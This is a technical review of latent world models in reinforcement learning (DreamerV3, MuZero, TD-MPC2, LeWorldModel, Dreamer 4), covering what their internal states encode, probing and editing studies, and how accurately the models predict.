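$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

In a Minecraft inventory, decoding 60 blocks of stone as 50 adds 100 times as much plain squared error as missing a single diamond. After symlog, missing the diamond adds about 15 times as much error as miscounting the stone, so training favors recording the diamond in the latent state much more strongly than plain squared error would. Symlog doesn't help with small objects in images, because DreamerV3 doesn't apply it to pixels. For rewards and values, the networks predict probabilities over exponentially spaced bins, which keeps a reward of 1,000 from producing gradients a thousand times larger than those from a reward of 1.

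### Learning from imagined rollouts

To train the actor and critic, DreamerV3 encodes a stretch of stored experience and uses the resulting latent states as starting points. From each one, the actor picks an action, $f$ computes the next $h$, the prior samples a $\hat z$, and the model predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats for 15 steps without decoding any pictures. The critic supplies an estimate of what comes after the end of the rollout. Working backwards, the return at each imagined step is

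$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\right), \qquad \gamma = 0.997,\ \lambda = 0.95$$

where $v$ is the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to make an action more likely if its return beat the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short, with a small bonus for staying random enough to explore.

Sampling $\hat z$ allows DreamerV3 to learn the plan that MuZero's search left out in the version of the room where walking carries a penalty of 0.2. The lamp is lit in about half of DreamerV3's rollouts and dark in the rest. If the prior has learned how the lamp relates to the door, the actor can learn to walk only when the lamp is lit, which earns the full 0.4.

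The actor learns from rollouts of a kind that the world model was never trained on. During the world model's training, every $h_t$ is computed from codes that the posterior produced using the real images, so the dynamics loss tests predictions one step ahead. The actor's rollouts last 15 steps, with the model taking its own samples as input, and no loss compares them with what really happened. MuZero is trained on five steps of its own output, but its loss covers only rewards, values and policies.

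When it acts in the real environment, DreamerV3 updates $h_t$, encodes the picture, and samples an action from the actor, without looking ahead or using the prior or the decoders. A correction to the predicted reward would change MuZero's next search, but it wouldn't affect DreamerV3's actions until the actor had trained on new rollouts. A system like DreamerV3 that revised its model would therefore have to revise its policy too.

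Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with one set of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers usually tune for each task. On Atari, it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. In Minecraft, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and the agent earns a reward for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, each on one graphics processor in about nine days. At the end of training, however, the agent found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, according to the first version of the paper. The researchers had also made blocks break faster. Breaking one normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, and they estimated the chance of a random policy doing that at about $10^{-560}$.

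### What reconstruction keeps, and what it can miss

Hafner and colleagues also tested which training signals DreamerV3 depends on by blocking either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss, whereas MuZero gained little from an added decoder.

In the motor room, DreamerV3 keeps the wall colour but is less certain to keep the lamp, as is MuZero with an added decoder. Suppose the walls fill 3,000 pixels of a 64 by 64 picture, the lamp fills 4, and the image loss is the squared error summed over pixels and colour channels. A model that has lost the wall colour does best by painting the walls the average of red and blue, which gives an error of 1,500. A model that has lost the lamp paints it grey, for an error of 3. Recording either adds at most 0.07 to the representation loss, so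 a model with enough capacity and training should keep both. But the walls' error is 500 times larger, so it dominates the early gradients and takes priority when capacity is limited. If the lamp were a single pixel that brightened by a tenth, losing it would add less than 0.01 to the image loss, so dropping it could lower the total loss.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, make this complaint about pixel losses in general. They built a benchmark to expose the problem by shrinking the objects that matter in standard robot-control tasks, in one case to a third of their size. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, trained a new decoder on the frozen latent states of several agents. In their sample pictures from DreamerV3, objects that mattered for the task appeared briefly and then faded. Lu, Xia and colleagues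 (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found that DreamerV3's model lost the ball. Adding a reconstruction loss on the ball's pixels helped, but this requires someone to know in advance that the ball matters.

### Other training signals

Several systems drop the decoder and shape the latent state in other ways. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 continuous-control tasks, is close to MuZero in spirit. Like MuZero it plans when it acts, by optimising a short sequence of actions inside the model. Its training is sometimes summed up as reward and value, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes out a third term for this family of methods:

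$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

This is a squared-error version of EfficientZero's consistency loss, so it too lets the encoder drop the wall colour.

*MuDreamer* (2024) moved Dreamer in the same direction by training its latent states to predict value, reward, continuation and the action the agent has just taken. Predicting the action favours recording whatever the agent can change. When the agent lights the lamp by hand, the change in the lamp helps identify that action, but the colour of the walls doesn't help because no action changes it.

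The reconstruction-free Dreamers of 2026 keep the RSSM and replace the picture as the target with an embedding, the vector that the first stage of the encoder computes from the picture. R2-Dreamer matches the current latent state to the current embedding $e_t$. It maps the latent state to a vector $k_t$ of the same length, computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of $k_t$ and feature $j$ of $e_t$ over a batch of data, and minimises

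$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum pushes each feature of the latent vector to track its counterpart in the embedding. The second penalizes duplication among features, which prevents collapse, where the encoder gives every picture nearly the same vector. Correlations ignore scale, so a feature for the lamp counts as much as one for the walls, however few pixels the lamp fills, provided the embedding contains a lamp feature. Morihira and colleagues report results competitive with DreamerV3 on standard tasks, substantial gains on the tasks with shrunken objects, and training 1.59 times as fast.

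Two others predict the *next* embedding. In the motor room, this directly rewards keeping the lamp in the latent state, because the model can use it to predict what the door will look like, and this loss has no free allowance of 1 nat. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, tested the idea on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Their model scored 16.2%, against 14.5% for DreamerV3, a difference within the noise. With neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction, the score fell to 3.2%. So Dreamer needs some rich target, but it doesn't have to be pixels. NE-Dreamer, by Bredis and colleagues, makes its prediction with a transformer that reads the history of latent states. It clearly beat DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer at the same model size on four maze tasks that require memory. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they changed the target from the next embedding to the current one.

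LeWorldModel goes furthest and does without rewards altogether. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train an encoder and a predictor with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term alone would lead to collapse, since constant vectors are perfectly predictable. The second projects a batch of latent vectors $Z$ onto random directions and penalises any departure from a bell curve, which forces the vectors to spread out. A feature that varies between visits but stays constant within each one, such as the wall colour, satisfies both terms well, whether or not it matters for a task. To act, the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to the latent vector of a goal picture. That distance depends on every encoded feature, so a goal picture with red walls may never quite match a blue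 room.

| System | What shapes the latent state | Does training require the wall colour? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | No |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, value, next latent state | No |
| MuDreamer | Reward, value, continuation, last action | No |
| R2-Dreamer | Reward, continuation, current embedding | Only if the embedding contains it |
| Dreamer-CDP, NE-Dreamer | Reward, continuation, next embedding | Only if the embedding contains it |
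| LeWorldModel | Next latent state, spread of latent states | No, but it favours it |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, continuation, current picture | Yes |

The case against reconstructing pixels is weaker when the task isn't known in advance. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore out of curiosity and similar drives, without task rewards shaping the world model, then trained policies for particular tasks inside it. They compared DreamerV3, which reconstructs its input, with two versions that don't, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer. Reconstruction generally gave the best results before any practice on the task, especially from images, though R2-Dreamer transferred well when the input was joint positions. The three versions also differ in their extra networks and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training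 signal. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that seemingly useless details, such as the colour of the walls, sometimes matter later.

### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3's successor returns to reconstructing pixels but changes almost everything else about the representation. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaces the RSSM with two transformers, trained one after the other. The first, the tokenizer, compresses each video frame into a set of continuous numbers instead of DreamerV3's discrete codes. It learns to reconstruct full frames after up to 90% of their patches have been removed, using a loss that combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. The tokenizer's weights are then frozen while the second transformer learns the dynamics. The second transformer receives the actions and noisy versions of the frames'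 representations, and learns to restore the clean representations. At run time, it generates each new frame from pure noise in four passes.

In DreamerV3, the reward and the dynamics both influence what the encoder records. Dreamer 4 finishes training its tokenizer before introducing either, so they can't affect what it records, and later stages can't recover a detail it has dropped, such as a small lamp.

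Unlike DreamerV3, this dynamics model has no recurrent state. It predicts from a window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. If the agent lit the lamp by hand longer ago than that, the model can no longer use the frames that show this. DreamerV3 might have kept that fact in its recurrent state, $h_t$.

Dreamer 4's policy still learns from imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues add task inputs that can read the world model's internal states but can't influence them, so the predicted future depends on the agent's actions and not on its goal. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game, and obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. DreamerV3 obtained them in 0.4%, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because DreamerV3's episodes were half as long and its actions simpler. Dreamer 4's world model needs few examples of actions. When only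 100 of the 2,541 hours included the player's mouse and keyboard inputs, it achieved 85% of the improvement that the full record brought on one measure of picture accuracy, and all of it on another.

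## What information do the internal states contain?

The training loss determines what a latent state needs to contain, but a trained network may keep extra information or fail to learn some of what it needs. To find out what the states contain, researchers decode them into images, train probes to predict particular quantities from them, edit them, or remove parts of the network.

### Reading a latent state

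A decoder gives the quickest overview of the latent state because it shows the whole scene at once. Unlike DreamerV3's decoder, one trained on a frozen model doesn't shape the latent state. With either kind, a missing object is hard to interpret, because the decoder may leave out a ball of a few pixels even when the latent state contains its position.

A probe looks for one quantity. A linear probe predicts the quantity $y$ from the latent state $z$ as

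$$\hat y = w \cdot z + b$$

where researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to examples for which they know $y$. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1. Always guessing the average $\bar y$ gives 0, and anything worse is negative. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself. A large enough network could learn to find the ball in the raw picture without a world model. Researchers therefore run the same probe on raw pixels and on an untrained network for comparison, and train another on shuffled labels.

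A probe can have high accuracy even if it always gives the same answer. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) tested whether recurrent models remember the layout of a maze. In the smaller mazes, giving the same answer everywhere was 80.8% accurate for the walls, so 85% accuracy from a probe would have been only weak evidence of memory.

A probe can also succeed by using a quantity that is correlated with the one it was trained to detect. Suppose a researcher records visits to the motor room in which nobody touches the lamp, and trains a probe to tell whether the motor is running. The probe could be right every time by reading the lamp, even if the latent state contains nothing about motors. To check, the researcher can test the probe on visits where the agent finds the lamp dark and then lights it by hand. A probe that reads only the lamp would wrongly classify the motor as running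 every time.

### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose the latent state stores the lamp's state twice, as two numbers $u$ and $v$ that are both $+1$ when the lamp is lit and $-1$ when it is dark. The dynamics model predicts the door from $u$ alone. A probe that reads $v$ is never wrong, but changing $v$ doesn't affect the predicted door. A probe that reads $u$ is equally accurate, so we can't tell the two probes apart by accuracy alone.

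To tell them apart, researchers often shift the activations $h$ along the probe's own direction and watch the output:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. A change in the output shows that the network is sensitive to this direction, but a large enough push in a random direction would often change the output too. A better test checks for a particular change. Shifting "lamp" from dark to lit should light the lamp in the predicted picture and leave the walls their original colour, and an equally large random shift should not do the same.

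### MuZero's latent states

In an early study of MuZero's latent states, *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and velocity, describe the true state, while MuZero's latent state had four numbers. When they projected the encoded states into three dimensions, they saw a bent and stretched version of the grid of positions and velocities. MuZero had largely recovered the state without being trained to predict it. This makes sense because the value depends on how long the car needs to reach the goal, which depends on both its position and its velocity.

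They then traced one successful run in two ways, first by encoding every real observation, then by encoding only the first and applying the dynamics model from there. The two paths should have coincided, but the dynamics model's states moved to a completely different region. This kept happening across experiments, as one might expect, because the loss never compares the two kinds of state.

The drift between encoded and predicted states did surprisingly little harm. Agents that saw the real state only once every ten steps all still solved the task. The distance between the two states is therefore a poor measure of error in plain MuZero, since the prediction function only has to return the right values for both. Adding a loss that pulled them together, much like EfficientZero's consistency loss, sped up learning on MountainCar but didn't help with balancing a pole. One agent trained with this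 loss still solved MountainCar with up to 200 steps between observations, though de Vries and colleagues ran that test only once.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* extends the analysis to 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Guei, Ju and colleagues added a decoder for every game and a consistency loss for the Atari games. The decoder had no consistent effect on play. The score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman.

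When the encoder had just processed the real position, the decoder drew the stones in Go accurately and made a few mistakes on Gomoku's larger board. In the Atari games, it drew most outlines correctly but left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. But an agent can hardly score 359 in Breakout without tracking the ball, so the latent state probably contains information about the ball in a form the decoder didn't draw. A probe for the ball's position would be a better test.

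The decoded images got worse as the dynamics model predicted further ahead. The boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by step 20, while small moving objects in the Atari games degraded sooner. Guei and colleagues also compared decoded rollouts with real games over whole games. In Go and Gomoku, the rollouts stayed close to the real game even when they started from the first move. In the Atari games, only predictions five steps ahead stayed close, and the rollouts used in training are also five steps long.

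MuZero can still play well because its search averages many predicted values. Suppose a move is worth 0.6, and the predictions below it in the tree are 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. Each is off by 0.1 or 0.2, but their average is 0.6. Guei and colleagues measured this effect by averaging values over 1, 15 and 30 predicted steps. In Go, the averages over 15 and 30 steps had much smaller errors than single values. In Pong, averaging made no real difference because the errors tended to have the same sign. Those errors stayed within bounds, though, and an error that is the same for every move doesn't change which move looks best.

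Search trees also contain positions that can't occur. One Gomoku tree included a move onto an occupied point and further moves after Black had won. The decoded boards were blurry, but the predicted values generally still matched the result up to about ten steps after the end of the game.

Guei and colleagues give a theoretical argument that planning can still find the best move with a flawed model. They assume that the model's errors average out, which fits their results for Go better than those for Pong. Planning also can't always compensate for the errors. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and left Pong unchanged, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. They had trained the Atari models with only 18 simulations per move.

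All of these results come from an altered MuZero, and the quality of the decoder's pictures depended heavily on the weight given to its loss. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, and the consistency loss made them clearer still. The pictures therefore partly reflect how strongly the network was trained to produce good ones. To learn what a MuZero trained only on rewards, values and policies represents, it would be cleaner to freeze the network before training the probes or the decoder.

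### Models that predict pictures

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two frozen models whose training targets are images. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in several passes. Zhang took 10,000 frames from each of two Atari games and read the true positions from the console's memory. The table gives the $R^2$ for Breakout at each model's best layer.

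| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

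The almost perfect results for the paddle and the score are little evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball is a better test, since the pixel probe fails on it completely. But an $R^2$ of 0.58 for the ball is poor, because the typical error is 65% of what it would be if the probe always guessed the ball's average height. In Pong, which has fewer objects, both models reached at least 0.95 for the ball.

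In IRIS, most of this information was present before the transformer. Probes on the part that produces the codes already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals with change over time, which a probe on single frames can't measure well. The choice of probe mattered more in DIAMOND. At one late layer, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball and a nonlinear one scored 0.91, so the layer contained the position in a form that a weighted sum couldn't recover.

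Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions and used the KL divergence to measure how much the predicted codes changed. The change grew with the size of the shift, $\alpha$, with a correlation of about 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle. This is weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations. When the effect is small, as it was here, the KL divergence grows roughly with $\alpha^2$ in any direction that affects the output. Over evenly spaced shifts starting from zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is also about 0.97, so a random direction could give the same result. The size of the change is more informative. At the largest shift Zhang reports, shifting along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting along the ball direction. But the KL divergence doesn't show whether the predicted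 ball moved to the right place, or moved at all.

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel, which trains without pictures as targets, and found that it encodes positions much better than rotations or speeds. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the cube's true position. The correlation was only 0.06 for the cube's rotation about the vertical axis and 0.10 for the speeds of the arm's joints. Nonlinear probes raised these two to 0.16 and 0.39. The encoder sees one frame at a time, so it can't observe speed directly, but the predictor receives three frames in this task and might work it out from them. (*Understanding the limits of latent world models*, which also uses probes, treats the observability of velocity as a factor to vary by itself.)

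Models with equally good probe results didn't always plan equally well. In a simple task with two rooms, probes recovered the agent's position from both LeWorldModel and a rival called PLDM with a correlation of 0.996, yet PLDM planned better. Maes and colleagues think the difference may lie in the dynamics model or the planner. Adding a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel lowered its success rate at pushing a T-shaped block into place from 96% to 86%.

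### Edits that ought to improve a prediction

If a probe has found information that a world model uses, correcting that information should make the model's predictions more accurate. The improvement should last for some time, since each prediction feeds into the next. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for both effects in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, which combines random latent states like Dreamer's with a transformer. They let each model predict four steps on its own, edited its activations once, and then let it predict eight more.

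One edit applies the smallest change to the activations that would make a probe read the correct value. A second edit, for comparison, replaces the activations with those the model computes from the real observation. It needs the right answer, so it isn't practical, but it gives a sense of how much an edit at that point could achieve. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for the map squares in Crafter.

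| Model | Probe edit: edited step | Probe edit: next eight steps | Replacement: edited step | Replacement: next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | +0.28 | +0.19 | +2.71 | +1.24 |
| DIAMOND | +0.89 | +0.21 | +15.23 | +10.76 |
| STORM | +2.17 | +2.06 | +8.32 | +3.62 |

The probe edit recovered only a small part of the possible gain in DreamerV3 and DIAMOND. Replacing the activations improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and it beat the best of ten learned editing methods in eight of them. The exception was DreamerV3 on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, where an edit trained directly on the predicted picture did better. Many of the smaller gains are within statistical noise. Yao and colleagues had only 15 examples from Crafter for fitting their editors and limited the size of the edits, so better probes might recover more of the gain.

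They then traced how the edits' effects lasted by resetting one part of the state at a time to its unedited value. In DreamerV3, the effect persisted through the recurrent state, which serves as the model's memory. The edit had changed only the random part of the latent state, so its effect on later predictions depended on the change entering the recurrent state at the next step.

A small model gave a clearer positive result. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen trained a recurrent network with 192 hidden numbers on two discs that move around and collide. They compared its hidden states in pairs of runs that were identical until one disc's velocity changed, and used the differences to find a few directions for editing. A single edit confined to four directions made the network predict the intended new future for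 12 steps, including the later effects on collisions. The effect quickly spread through the rest of the hidden state, so editing the four directions changes the network's predictions, but they don't form a separate store for velocity. Edits to position failed the tests of whether only the intended quantity had changed. The network's task was also easier than DreamerV3's, because it received noisy positions and velocities instead of images, and its training data included runs with altered velocities.

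### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Researchers use circuit extraction to find a small part of a network that can do a task alone. In the differentiable version, they assign each weight an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They train these numbers to preserve performance while pushing as many as possible to 0, and delete the weights whose numbers reach 0.

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) used a differentiable method to study how DreamerV3 stores and acts on memories. Subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters retained full performance on the task. Edits to the network guided by these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. The edits are stronger evidence that the subnetworks matter than their small size, because they test a particular change in behaviour.

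A small subnetwork that can do the task isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. Sobotka found that the circuits appear early in training, and that applying them as masks improved undertrained models. Choosing which weights to delete can therefore add some skill, so the search may partly create the circuit rather than just find it. Since DreamerV3 acts without using its prior, a circuit that retains full performance could also be useless for imagined rollouts.

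### Plans inside a model-free agent

Some of the most detailed evidence about internal states comes from agents that have no separate world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network keeps 32 numbers per layer for each square of the board. Using only these numbers, linear probes predicted from which side the agent would next enter the square and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans improved as it waited.

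They then tried to change the agent's plans by adding the probes' vectors to its activations. They built levels with a short and a long route and tried to steer the agent onto the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by that route. In the last layer, edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded 80.6% of the time in that layer, against 4.1%, but only 56.2% of the time in the first layer, against 31.5%. Unlike Zhang's measure, this test shows that the behaviour changed in the way the probes predicted.

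*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plans of a network of the same design can be read without probes. A channel in this network is a grid with one number per square. A high number in one channel might mean that a box on that square will move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that hold paths. When they stopped these channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

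The weights between these channels contain part of a transition model. A box that moves right arrives at the next square to the right, and the weights extend the plan to that square. The network plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative numbers at walls stop paths from growing through them. Negative numbers can also spread back along a path that has reached a dead end, until another path replaces it. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, but they understood enough to change what the agent could do. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

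## How accurately do the models predict, and do the agents need them to?

A latent state that contains the ball's position is of little use for planning if the dynamics model predicts the wrong next position. The direct test is to have a trained model predict the results of some actions, take the same actions in the real environment, and compare. But Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Motion Simulator* that most studies of world models report only the agent's score. Several studies that did measure prediction accuracy found successful agents with inaccurate models.

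### MuZero predicts its own choices best

The earlier evidence, from 2020 and 2023, concerns MuZero. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. All three environments are deterministic, so each sequence of actions has a single true outcome. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the discounted rewards that really followed with the ones the model predicted:

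$$\text{error} = \left|\ \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r^k\ \right|$$

When they evaluated an agent's own policy this way, the error was close to zero for the shortest sequences and grew steadily with $h$. They looked no further ahead than the models had in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. A value-equivalent model would have no error here, so in practice MuZero's loss doesn't produce a value-equivalent model, even for the policy that generated the data.

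He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, and found that the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents reached later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can find, because a longer search won't find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

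To see how much this matters for planning, they ran MuZero's search with and without the learned policy as a guide. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the results depended mainly on the model. Without the guide, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the guide, planning improved modestly on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never beat it in Breakout.

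The learned policy guides MuZero's search through the term $P(z,a)$ in the selection formula, which multiplies the bonus for trying an action. Suppose the search has passed through a state 50 times without trying one of its four actions. If each action has a $P$ of 0.25, the untried action's bonus is $0.25 \times \sqrt{50} \times 1.25 \approx 2.2$. No other action could score that high after so many visits, so the search would have tried this one long before. If the untried action's $P$ is 0.01, its bonus is only 0.09, and the search ignores it as long as any other action scores higher. The policy gives a high $P$ to actions the agent usually takes, which are also the most common in the model's training data. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the paths explored by a search guided by the policy had smaller value errors than those explored by an unguided search.

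### What search adds to MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* measures how much MuZero's performance depends on searching its model. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues restricted the search in different ways on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9x9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

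| What the agent uses deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions when tested | 100% |

Search helps mostly during training. Once trained, most agents could choose actions without it and lose little performance, although it remained important in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still did reasonably well in Go and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and prediction errors have little time to grow over two steps.

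Hamrick and colleagues found that replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator at test time raised the median score by only about 2 percentage points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator for that game also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

Even with the perfect simulator, performance collapsed when the search tried all actions equally, because the value network's estimates were poor for positions that follow unlikely actions. So the learned policy keeps the search away from errors in both the value network and the model. He and colleagues had removed the value network from their search, which suggests that the model's errors alone can make an unguided search fail.

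Planning also helped little in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much search hurt performance. Searching with the perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have reached if trained directly on the new mazes.

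### A stricter standard: faithfulness

Errors in predicted reward are a natural measure for MuZero, which trains only on rewards, values and policies. In *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, from October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose a standard that doesn't depend on the task. They call a latent world model faithful if, once it has received enough observations, it meets two conditions:

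- **Dynamics equivariance.** Predicting the next latent state gives the same result as encoding the next real observation, so $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$, where $\hat f$ is the dynamics model.
- **State sufficiency.** Two situations that have the same latent state are the same in the environment.

The two-state model of the motor room can meet the equivariance condition perfectly, but it fails state sufficiency because it gives rooms with red walls and rooms with blue walls the same vector. It was good enough for the original reward, so an unfaithful model can still be good enough for a given task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose the stricter standard so that a faithful model could be used for any task in its environment.

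They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2\left(z_H, \hat z_H\right)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state the model predicts after $H$ steps without new observations, and $z_H$ is the one it encodes from what really happened. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than the average latent state. LRC can be high even when the encoder has collapsed, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train nonlinear probes to recover the true physical state. As a check on LRC, they used the probes to convert predicted latent states into physical quantities and scored those instead. The two scores ranked the models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. (A Spearman correlation compares rankings: 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

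They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three deliberately simple tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent swings a hanging pole upright, and in Reacher it moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained each model on pictures and, separately, on the true state, which includes the velocities, with four random seeds for each combination. The test data were 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. DreamerV3 samples its predictions at random, so they averaged 500 of its rollouts from each starting point.

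### High scores with inaccurate rollouts

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 often earned high rewards when given pictures as input, even though their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. The table shows some CartPole results. The two models in the picture rows received one picture at a time along with the true velocities, which the researchers added to see if they helped.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
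|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, picture and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, picture and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With images instead of the true state, TD-MPC2 lost nearly all of its prediction accuracy at 30 steps but only 13 points of reward, while LeWorldModel stayed accurate but lost three quarters of its reward. LeWorldModel's small errors matter more than TD-MPC2's large ones because it has no policy or value network, so it has to plan the whole swing-up, which takes more than 30 steps, inside the model.

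Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found no clear connection between reward and LRC in a much larger TD-MPC2 model, which Hansen and colleagues had trained on 30 control tasks. Across these tasks, the Spearman correlation at 30 steps was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. In most of the simulated walker tasks, reward was close to the maximum while LRC was close to zero. This is only one trained model, but it received the true state as input, so difficulty interpreting images can't explain the result.

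Planning can succeed even when LRC is low. In another experiment, the researchers planned CartPole movements with the true simulator and added errors by hand. Adding noise to the dynamics lowered both LRC and reward. But when they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, reward could stay high while LRC collapsed. This is because a small error in the starting state grows over a long rollout, but the planner starts again from a new observation at every step.

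### Why pictures make prediction harder

Part of the problem is that a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Probes recovered positions well from both kinds of model, with errors mostly 0 to 7% as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% as large as the control's, and were considerably larger in the models trained on pictures.

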